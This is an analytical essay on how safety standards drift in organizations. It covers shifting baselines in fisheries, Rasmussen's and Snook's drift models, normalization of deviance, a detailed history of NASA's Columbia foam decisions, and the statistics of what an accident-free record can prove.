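In Vaughan's explanation of the *Challenger* launch, engineers and managers kept meeting the same problem and finding reasons to accept it. A standard can also slip without anyone giving reasons, when the people who knew the old one retire and nobody tells their successors. It can also slip when people still believe in it but lack the time or money to meet it. Researchers in ecology and industrial safety have described these processes. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about how to restore the standard.

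### Turnover and forgetting

Pauly described the ecological version, the shifting baseline, in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it first saw as its baseline. It may correctly measure the decline during its own career, but nobody adds up the declines across generations. Pauly worried that managers would therefore set their targets too low. If they try to restore a stock to its level of thirty years ago, they may be choosing a time when it was already badly depleted. Accounts of earlier abundance often existed, but fisheries scientists had no accepted way to use anecdotes.

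In 2005 researchers published one of the first quantitative tests of the idea. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Compared with the young fishers, the old ones named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites that had once been abundant or productive and were now depleted. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common, even though many living people could remember when they were.

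A gap between old and young does not prove that a baseline has shifted. Someone with forty years at sea has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone with five, even if the fish have not changed, although a factor of 25 would be hard to explain that way. Old people may also remember the past as better than it was. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) therefore sets two conditions. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must agree with the biological data. If both are met, a difference between age groups or levels of experience suggests generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. The paper distinguishes this from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they saw themselves and believe that things were always as they are now.

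Both kinds turned up among the British public. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used large online questionnaires about ten bird species and found evidence of a shift, while noting that others had produced little evidence. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the level participants considered normal changed with each generation. A few participants had personal amnesia, judging the birds' present numbers well but remembering no change. Older participants judged more accurately how far the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined, and they were more likely to support conserving them.

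*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* compared people with more and less experience and found that experience had no significant effect on their ideas of a species' current, maximum or target abundance. A power analysis suggested that even if a larger sample made the effect detectable, it would be too small to matter much in practice. The study found signs of generational amnesia for only one of six species, in the form of a "lifting" baseline.

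Support for generational amnesia is more consistent among people who fish for a living. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73 percent of the older beach-seine fishers recognized one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. Some fish that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait had become the main catch. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also found that older fishers tended to see a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did. Generational amnesia is therefore real in some places and weak or absent in others, so a decline in conditions and a change of staff are not enough to show that it has occurred.

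In Pauly's account, the standard for judging a fish stock shifts through turnover and forgetting. Overfishing has separate causes, and the shifting baseline explains why each generation tolerates the depletion. The standard shifts more slowly when careers are long, and when older colleagues talk about the past and younger ones believe them. A reliable record of the original state could correct the standard quickly, even if the stock took decades to recover.

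### Pressure towards a boundary nobody sees

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents the best-known model of organizational drift, which does not involve forgetting. The model draws on decades of research on industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. It treats all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization fails economically; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work can end in an accident.

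Instructions never settle every detail, so people have some freedom in how they work. They vary their methods as conditions change from day to day, and Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. The variations would have no overall direction on their own, but workers discover which methods take less effort, and managers reward the ones that cost less. These two pressures push work away from the economic and workload boundaries and therefore towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to accept more risk.

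People would stop short of the safety boundary if they could see it, but Rasmussen thought they usually cannot, partly because of engineers' precautions. A hazardous plant has several independent defences so that no single failure causes a disaster. If one lapses, the others still work and nothing visible happens. How close one worker is to an accident then depends on which defences people in other departments have let slip, which the worker cannot know. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. Skipping a check brings immediate savings, but the loss of protection may stay hidden for years.

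Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He mapped the decisions behind the accident. Equipment added at the shipyard had made the ship heavier, truck companies had routines for carrying excess loads, and there were too many passengers. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge and put its crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. People in different parts of the business made these choices at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see how the choices combined. A normal variation in one person's behaviour was then enough to trigger the accident. Rasmussen believed that if that person had acted differently, something else would have triggered it later.

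In Rasmussen's view, the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because safety campaigns counter the two gradients only while they last. Wider safety margins help less than one might expect because people adapt to them and use them up. Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. He thought working close to a known boundary might even be safer than demanding a large margin that would erode unpredictably under pressure.

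The model also implies that drift can reverse without anyone changing their mind. If the push towards cheaper work weakens and the push towards safety does not, practice should move back. Competitive pressure is only one source of drift, however, because the gradient towards less effort would remain even in an organization with a generous budget and no competitors. The model is a diagram that shows the direction of drift, but an inspector could not use it to calculate how far a plant had moved or when it would reach the boundary.

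### Local practice and written rules

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots, who were under the control of an airborne radar plane, had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24 helicopters (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). Military and civilian investigators spent almost two years on the case with virtually unlimited resources, but Snook (2000) observes in *Friendly Fire* that they found no culprit. He attributed the shootdown to practical drift, which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

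Planners write an operation's procedures for times when its units depend closely on one another. Usually, the units work with little contact. Each unit finds some of the rules slow or clumsy for its own work, adapts them, and teaches the adapted version to newcomers. That version works, so the unit has no reason to doubt it, but its members still assume that everyone else follows the written rules. The drift does no harm until the units suddenly have to coordinate and each acts on false assumptions about how the others work.

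In northern Iraq, written orders required fighters to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered it, but helicopter crews regularly went in first. The day's tasking order contained no details of the helicopter flight. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the controller therefore gave the fighter pilots none, and they did not know that friendly helicopters were flying in the airspace they had come to clear.

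Practical drift starts when a general rule fits a local job poorly. It can happen without financial pressure or competition, although haste would make a clumsy rule more irritating. Regular contact between units would slow the drift because people would learn what other units actually do. Commanders could reverse it by enforcing the written rule or by rewriting the rule to suit the work. Snook's concept gives no reason to prefer either remedy. A departure from procedure may be a hazard or an improvement that nobody has written down.

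The same shootdown also fits another theory. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, used it to try out a model in which accidents result from inadequate control over safety at each level of an organization. Snook saw units adapting sensibly to their work, while an investigator using this model would look at the controls that should have kept the units' practices compatible. A well-documented accident contains so many events that several models can account for it, so a good fit with one case is weak evidence for any of them.

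### Small steps under scarcity

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) also explains why people do not notice how far they have moved. As Barkett and colleagues summarize it, organizations under sustained competitive pressure drift incrementally towards the boundary of safe operation, and each small adaptation makes the next one easier to rationalize. For example, an airline workshop that is short of mechanics might lengthen the time between inspections by a tenth. After ten such increases, the interval would be about 2.6 times as long, although nobody had proposed an increase of more than a tenth.

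Scarcity drives the drift in Dekker's account, as it does in Rasmussen's. The size of the steps also matters, because people compare each proposal with present practice. In that respect Dekker's account resembles Pauly's, but in Dekker's the baseline can shift even if nobody leaves. A mechanic could take part in all ten decisions and still be surprised by the total change. Requiring every proposal to state the original interval would make the accumulated change hard to overlook. Ending the scarcity would remove the reason for an eleventh step, but it would not necessarily undo the first ten, because the workshop would by then have a justification for each.

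An accident can reverse a decline in standards when nothing else does. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, describe a cycle proposed by Heimann (2005), in which organizations that handle dangerous technology begin by guarding against harmful actions. Because these precautions work, accidents are rare and the precautions start to look wasteful. The organizations then keep removing the ones that seem unnecessary until there is a major failure.

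### Pressure, turnover or reinterpretation

The differences are easier to see in a single case. Suppose a chemical plant's manual requires a monthly test of a relief valve, but the maintenance crew now tests it every three months, and nothing has gone wrong.

Rasmussen's model is a reason to look at the crew's budget and working hours. If managers have cut both, the crew may be doing as many tests as it can. Its members might still think monthly tests are right, and would resume them without persuasion if they had the time. If there was no pressure from cost or effort, the model does not explain why the interval changed in one direction.

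On Pauly's account, the crew's length of service would matter most. If nobody now at the plant has ever done a monthly test, they may understand regular testing to mean a test every three months. Their standard could have shifted even in a plant with ample money and no competitors, as long as something once made the tests less frequent and the people who remembered the old interval then left. Extra funds would change nothing, because the crew would not know there was anything to restore. An old logbook recording the monthly tests might be enough to correct their standard.

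Vaughan would look in the minutes of the plant's engineering meetings. Perhaps the valve once stuck during a test, and the engineers reasoned that a valve that sticks briefly is still safe. They know the original rule, so they would learn nothing new from the logbook, and they sincerely believe their analysis has replaced that rule. Correcting them would take evidence that their analysis was wrong, or an outsider with the authority to reject it.

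All of this can happen in the same plant over time. A budget cut makes the tests less frequent, the engineers find a justification, and after a few retirements nobody knows that the interval was ever shorter. Restoring the budget in the first year would probably bring the monthly tests back. After ten years it might not, and an investigator arriving then could wrongly conclude that the budget cut had played no part.

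### Drift seen from after the accident

The case studies behind these models nearly all start from a disaster, which makes them vulnerable to hindsight bias. An investigator who knows that a ship capsized can pick out the decisions that led to it and put them in order, but the people on board faced those decisions mixed with hundreds of others that played no part in the capsizing. The steady movement in one direction that the investigator sees may be part of an irregular path that happened to end badly.

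The strongest reason for caution comes from Rasmussen himself, who observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants who want to strike can do so by "working-according-to-rules". Researchers had found operators modifying instructions even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are unusually strict. After any accident, then, an investigator will easily find someone who broke a rule, but would also find broken rules in a plant that had run safely for thirty years. A list of broken rules therefore shows little unless the investigator compares it with an ordinary day at a similar plant.

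Accident inquiries also have a selection problem, because plants that drift without having an accident are seldom investigated. Suppose that 1,000 plants have four serious accidents, and investigators find drift in three of the four cases. If 300 of the plants had drifted, their accident rate was 1 percent, about seven times the rate of the others. But if 750 had drifted, the rate was 0.4 percent in both groups, and drift made no difference. The four accident reports would be the same in either case, so investigators would also need to count how many of the plants without accidents had drifted.

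Barkett and colleagues, who apply these ideas to AI developers, concede much of this. They chose their three historical cases, *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also admit that the full evidence exists only after the predicted failure has happened.

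The objection undermines any estimate of how dangerous drift is in general, but it does not show that drift is imaginary. Some of the evidence about *Challenger* comes from documents written before the accident, and hindsight cannot have altered the erosion limits that engineers recorded in 1984. The surveys of fishers and birdwatchers are less vulnerable to the objection. Researchers questioned ordinary people without waiting for a disaster, and the surveys could produce a negative result, as the comparison of experienced and inexperienced observers did.

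### What 33 studies contain

Research on industry has produced little of this kind. In February 2021 Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for work on the normalization of deviance or of risk and found 147 papers. They kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, and rail, leaving out those that dealt only with the space shuttle. Their list labels 13 of the 33 as conceptual articles, which discuss the idea without testing it. By the review's count, 21 studies used secondary data such as accident reports, and seven of the others were case studies. (Its figures add up to 34, so at least one must be wrong.)

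The review combines the findings of these papers into a cycle. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures encourage people to depart from a rule. If no loss follows and nobody responds properly to near misses, people grow used to the risk, and the departure becomes normal. The review presents this model as preliminary and untested. One researcher did all the coding, and the team did not rate the quality of the studies because so many were conceptual.

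Production pressure was among the components the papers mentioned most consistently, appearing in 11 of the 14 on healthcare. Only three of those 14 discussed people growing used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries. Pressure may therefore be a bigger cause of deviance in hospitals. But the figures count only what the papers discussed, and the review suggests that medical staff may be less open about risky habits because their profession stresses individual blame. The pressure is also not always commercial, since clinicians often said they had skipped a step to spare a patient discomfort or to avoid a measure they thought useless.

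The review shows that specialists in many fields find the concept useful for describing what they see. Barkett and colleagues overstate its findings when they cite it as having found consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. The reviewers searched for papers that used the concept, so the papers unsurprisingly reported it in their own industries, and the search could not have turned up an industry in which standards had held.

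A few of the studies looked at people doing their normal work. Naweed, Rainbird and Dance (2015) combined observation of train driving with interviews and simulated scenarios in a study of 28 participants. They reported that drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, and that on some journeys drivers routinely ran under cautionary signals the whole way. Paletz, Bearman and colleagues (2009) interviewed 28 people in aviation. Experienced pilots said they had become used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots.

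Such interviews can detect a change in habits before anything goes wrong, but they cannot separate the effects of an uneventful history, skill and the timetable. Sedlar and colleagues recommend experiments with invented workplace scenarios, in which researchers could vary one factor at a time. One question they leave for future work is whether people who depart from a rule without bad consequences become more likely to do it again.

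## Why the same failure recurred with Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before it was due to land, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing and opened a hole in the heat shield along its front edge. On re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's history and organization as much weight as the physical cause, because NASA had known since the first shuttle flight that debris was hitting the heat shield. The second part of the report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), contains most of the board's evidence on why NASA kept flying the shuttle.

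After *Challenger*, NASA had an official explanation of what had gone wrong and a list of reforms to make, so if slipped standards can recover, they should have recovered then.

### The rule against debris

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at −297 and −423 degrees Fahrenheit. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the tank, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. An inch or two of sprayed foam therefore covered most of the tank, and workers sculpted thicker ramps by hand around fittings such as the bipod, which attached the orbiter to the front of the tank.

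The original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that normally wears away in the heat of the ascent. The heat shield's designers relied on this rule. Parts of the shield were so soft that a thumbnail left a mark, and the shield had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped an inch.

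*Columbia* broke the rule on the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the orbiter to fly if they had known how much debris to expect. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with available images, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles.

### From hazard to maintenance

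Under NASA's written procedure, once officials had declared an In-Flight Anomaly, the responsible office had to resolve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. NASA declared one in 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp. It closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter's tiles, and the closing documents included no mention of correcting the cause of the foam loss.

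When the ramp lost foam again in January 1990, engineers blamed trapped gas and made small holes to vent it. The Board's experiments later called that explanation into question. Also in 1990, reviewers began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround issue", meaning a repair job between flights. In 1992, a 26-by-10-inch piece of foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called the damage an accepted risk and closed its record, while another wrote that the foam loss was not a safety issue.

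The labels "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue" contradicted each other. An accepted risk was a known threat that NASA considered tolerable and unlikely to recur, although foam loss had already recurred many times. A problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue was supposed to pose no threat. A third label, "in-family", covered problems that NASA had experienced, analysed and understood. After two flights in 1993, officials closed foam anomalies partly because they considered the debris in-family. The O-ring engineers had at least measured how much damage a ring could survive, but the Board found that NASA had not thoroughly supported its judgments about foam with engineering analysis.

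NASA could still react to a sudden change. In 1997 *Columbia* returned with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch, and engineers classified the damage as out-of-family. They traced the earlier-than-usual shedding to a new chemical used to make the foam, then thinned and vented the foam over the next nine missions. NASA closed the anomaly when the shedding had fallen to what it called an acceptable level, which according to the Board was merely the level NASA was used to. The engineers had corrected a departure from recent experience, but they had restored the shifted baseline, not the original rule.

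### STS-112 and the next launch

On 7 October 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* took off on mission STS-112. After 33 seconds, a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp, measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches, hit the ring connecting the tank to a booster and left a dent 3 inches deep.

NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier loss of bipod foam it had noticed. A board chaired by the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, decided against it. Instead, the board assigned the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December. An anomaly would have required an answer before the next mission, STS-113, which was due to launch on 10 November, but an action did not. The deadline later slipped until after STS-107, *Columbia*'s last mission, which delays had pushed behind flights with higher numbers.

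Officials discussed the foam at the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented a case for flying with these main points:

- Foam loss had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights.
- The design of the ramp had not changed, and experienced workers had applied the foam.
- The probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than before.

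The claim about the design was wrong because the ramp had changed. The workers' experience had not prevented the earlier losses. The statement about probability was accurate but gave no reason for confidence, because a constant risk can still be high. NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would keep its foam. Its calculation covered 61 flights and so excluded three known earlier losses. It also counted the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and in effect treated flights without pictures as undamaged. The Board later found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about one in ten.

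The reviewers argued about the wording. They rejected "not a safety-of-flight issue" and settled on "accepted risk", at least acknowledging that foam could do harm. The change had no effect on the tank or the launch. STS-113 launched at night, and no camera recorded whether its ramp held. Because the foam loss on STS-112 was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the readiness review for *Columbia*, and the review documents do not mention it.

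### Requests for pictures

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, photo analysts saw that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One camera was out of focus because its lens had been badly maintained. Bob Page, the analysts' chairman, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, senior managers indicated that the strike posed no safety problem and that the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend.

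Engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend to estimate the damage with a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Researchers had tested it with pieces of up to three cubic inches, but the piece that hit *Columbia* was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had exaggerated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's harder lower layer.

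The front edge of the wing was made of another material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A calculation based on tests with ice indicated that debris would penetrate it at angles above 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not break through. Some were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the analysts did not study the front edge further. They did agree that they needed to know exactly where the foam had struck.

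The Debris Assessment Team, the group of engineers analysing the strike, met on 21 January. Afterwards its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his superiors to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. A contractor's manager had separately asked Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration, how to get pictures. Austin and Hale both contacted the Defense Department, and by the next morning military staff had begun looking for suitable cameras.

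Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which oversaw the flight. When she heard about the contacts, she asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled the request about 90 minutes after making it. Ham had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, whose members took the cancellation as a final refusal. She later said she had not known they wanted pictures. Notes obtained by the Board record her saying that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures might be. The Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out what they would cost.

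The emails from those two days show that people at NASA still remembered the original concern about foam, but managers no longer acted on it. Ham reread the October case for flying and told Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review and had not questioned the case, and according to the Board, Ham was now concerned mainly with whether the next mission could launch on time. On 22 January she asked whether foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter. Austin answered that it was not, and that every review had concluded nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

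NASA had acted differently in December 1988, on the second flight after *Challenger*. When cameras showed debris hitting *Atlantis*, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm on its last flight, so its crew could have seen the damaged edge only on a spacewalk.

### What happened to the reforms

NASA had made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended, but not all of them lasted.

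| Reform sought after 1986 | What NASA did | Situation by January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| A safe booster joint | Redesigned and requalified the joint before flying again in 1988 | The joint played no part in the loss of *Columbia* |
| Stronger central management | Moved the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters | Johnson had been in charge again since 1996 |
| A safety office with direct authority | Created the office but let each space flight centre keep its own safety organization | The office still depended on shuttle managers |
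| A flight rate that matched resources | Stopped carrying private satellites | Managers were trying to fit ten flights into less than 16 months |

Erosion explains only some of this, since the safety office never received the authority the Commission wanted. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set out to cut shuttle costs by three to five percent a year. The Board describes this as a reaction to the perception that the agency had overreacted to *Challenger* and added too many layers of inspection. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed considerably less NASA oversight. NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, and increasingly monitored its performance from a distance.

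The dissent was public. NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the claim that the shuttle was mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, an engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend having government and contractor teams check each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, opposed moving control back to Houston. He argued for keeping the reformed arrangement because it had worked for ten years without a mishap. Kraft's committee had taken the same record as a reason to reduce oversight. O'Connor lost and resigned. He returned in 2002 as NASA's head of safety, and when a colleague called him about pictures of *Columbia*, he said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

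Whether NASA relapsed after *Challenger* depends on which standard is meant. NASA rebuilt the booster joint because its failure had destroyed a shuttle, but never restored the rule against debris. During the *Challenger* inquiry, program manager Arnold Aldrich even cited the handling of foam damage as an example of good risk management. The inspection of *Atlantis* in 1988 suggests that people had become more alert, but damage had been routine since 1981. The loss of *Columbia* therefore resulted from a long-standing departure from the debris rule that the reforms had not addressed. The shuttle's management and layers of inspection are better evidence of relapse, because NASA changed them after 1986 and later reversed or weakened those changes.

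The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the caution that followed its own investigation to fade in the same way. As Warwick reported, the Board had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. So it asked for changes to the organization as well as the hardware.

### Pressure without a competitor

Over the decade before the accident, the shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power. The workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. At headquarters, the civil service staff working on the shuttle shrank from 120 to 12.

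A deadline added to the strain. The International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget, and in 2001 the White House and Congress put NASA on what the Board called probation. To prove it could keep to a schedule, NASA planned to launch a station module called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002, program managers thought the launch would most likely happen in March or April 2004, but they kept the February target. Senior NASA managers denied that there was undue pressure, but employees said there was, and the Board agreed with the employees.

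All of this was production pressure. NASA also had to compete for public money, and when the station overspent, the extra cost had to come out of a budget whose only other large program was the shuttle. But NASA had no commercial rival for these flights, so it faced no competitive pressure. The Soviet space race was over, the shuttle no longer launched private satellites, and no other vehicle could carry the remaining station modules. Grounding the fleet to study the foam would have delayed the station and risked political support, but NASA would not have lost the work to another launcher.

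The February 2004 deadline cannot explain why NASA first came to accept foam as a risk. NASA was calling foam a maintenance matter in 1990 and an accepted risk in 1992, but it did not settle on the deadline until 2001. The Board believed that the schedule appeared to have influenced the later decision not to declare an anomaly after STS-112. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and put the Node 2 date out of reach. But the Board also concluded that managers had become conditioned over time not to see foam as a danger.

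### Vaughan's comparison

Vaughan joined the research staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and helped write *History As Cause* (2003), the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents. The chapter treats both as normalization of deviance. Like her earlier work on *Challenger*, it traces the conditions behind them to decisions made far above the engineers. It argues that budget constraints contributed to both losses and that the White House and Congress had to take responsibility for their part.

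The Challenger and Columbia accidents had similar histories. The shuttle's design allowed neither O-ring erosion nor tank debris, but both appeared within the first two flights. Each safe return made the damage more familiar. NASA then relaxed a formal barrier to launching in each case, waiving the O-ring constraint six times and downgrading the foam loss on STS-112 to an action. The worried engineers also bore the burden of proof both times. Thiokol's engineers had to show that the booster would fail, and the Debris Assessment Team needed a "requirement" to get the pictures that might have revealed the damage.

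Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits *Columbia* as well. The Debris Assessment Team had no clear place in NASA's hierarchy, and its doubts about Crater and the ice tests never fully reached the managers running the mission.

*Columbia* also differed from *Challenger* in important ways. O-ring damage became more frequent and more severe before *Challenger*, but the Board found that foam shedding had stayed relatively constant. The main change was in how NASA classified it. Thiokol's managers also overruled an explicit recommendation not to launch, whereas Ham cancelled a request without speaking to the engineers who had made it. Perrow's objection that Vaughan underrates managers' power is harder to apply to *Columbia*, because Ham used her authority but may not have known whom she was overruling.

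### Culture or money

The comparison is weak evidence about causes because both accidents happened in the same agency, with the same vehicle and a tight budget. Either NASA's culture or a chronic lack of money to fly safely on schedule could have led to similar decisions in 1986 and 2003. The Board wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether the budgets had threatened safety. A 1994 analysis had called the early cuts a healthy tightening, and the Board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk.

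Some details of the *Columbia* case are better explained by a lack of money, and others by culture. The launch pictures were poor because NASA's tracking cameras had declined, which the Board attributed to cuts in budget and staff. Culture better explains why managers cancelled the request to photograph the orbiter. Turning it for the photograph would have interrupted some experiments, but managers refused before finding out how much or asking the engineers why they wanted it. A lack of money also doesn't explain well why NASA called the foam a turnaround issue in 1990, before the deepest cuts, although the shuttle was already under pressure to fly regularly.

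Vaughan could reply that culture and money are not competing explanations, since years of scarcity had helped to form the culture. This is plausible, but it makes her account harder to test, because evidence of tight budgets and evidence of relaxed norms both support it. A better test would be an agency with NASA's habits and ample funds. NASA in the 1960s comes closest. Its share of the federal budget was then nearly four times what it later became, and it still lost three astronauts in the *Apollo 1* fire of 1967. But it was also racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, so schedule pressure could explain the fire as well.

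## What an uneventful record proves and how people read it

Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's managers defended flying partly by pointing to the flights that had come home safely. Smelser's case for launching in October 2002 relied on 112 flights on which foam had done no dangerous damage. Such a record is evidence, and statisticians can calculate how strong it is, but the shuttle's record was far too short to support the managers' confidence in it. Experiments on lucky escapes help explain why people rely on such records anyway.

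### What 24 safe flights could show

Suppose that every flight has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, and that no flight affects another. One flight then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* flights in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record cannot prove that *p* is zero, but it makes high values of *p* implausible. To decide where the implausible values begin, statisticians often look for the *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

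(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/*n* if *n* is more than about twenty, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, for example, the limit is about 1 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, explains that 95 percent confidence in such a limit means that if the true rate were above it, there would be at most a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what was known beforehand.

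The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The table compares the two estimates with loss-free records of different lengths.

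| Flights without a loss | 95% upper limit on the loss rate | Chance of this record if the rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (before *Challenger*) | 11.7% | 79% | 99.98% |
| 87 (between the accidents) | 3.4% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically zero | 5% |

Engineers and managers should both have expected 24 safe flights, so the flights barely helped to show whose estimate was right. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up favouring the managers' estimate by 56 to 44. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

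Hindsight estimates of the shuttle's early risk are much closer to the upper limit of nearly 12 percent than to 1 in 100,000. According to a news report carried by collectSPACE, a later NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. At those rates, NASA had about a 7 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. The estimates are uncertain, since Orr (2015), who contributed to NASA's analysis of the shuttle's software risk, cites a NASA study for a figure of 1 in 12.

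The 87 flights between the accidents were better evidence. They made a loss rate much above 1 in 30 implausible, and they favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by a factor of 2.4. But this calculation leaves out *Challenger*. Over all 112 flights before *Columbia*'s last, the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 would produce exactly one loss 37 percent of the time, and the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so about 0.1 percent of the time. The full record therefore favoured the engineers by more than 300 to 1, because the one failure was much more informative than the 111 successes.

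NASA could argue for starting a new count in 1988 because it had redesigned the joint that failed. Operators of other dangerous machines also restart their counts after a redesign. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) observes that engineers normally redesign a system after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete, so in effect they collect only data without catastrophic failures. The paper concludes that they should interpret such "good news" conservatively. An organization that restarts its count after every accident will nearly always have a clean record to cite.

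### Predicting the next stretch

A manager usually wants to know whether the next flights will be safe. To answer that with the Bayesian approach, the manager needs a starting belief about the failure rate, which they then revise using the data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a simple version that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before testing begins. After *n* clean trials, the average estimate of the failure rate is 1/(*n* + 2). For the shuttle in January 1986, after 24 clean flights, it was 1 in 26.

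With the same starting belief, the chance that the next *m* trials will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 24 safe flights, the chance of one more is 96 percent, but the chance of another 24 is only 51 percent. Under this assumption, a clean record has roughly even odds of repeating in full. A quiet month is therefore much stronger evidence for approving the next hour of work than for changing a rule for the next year.

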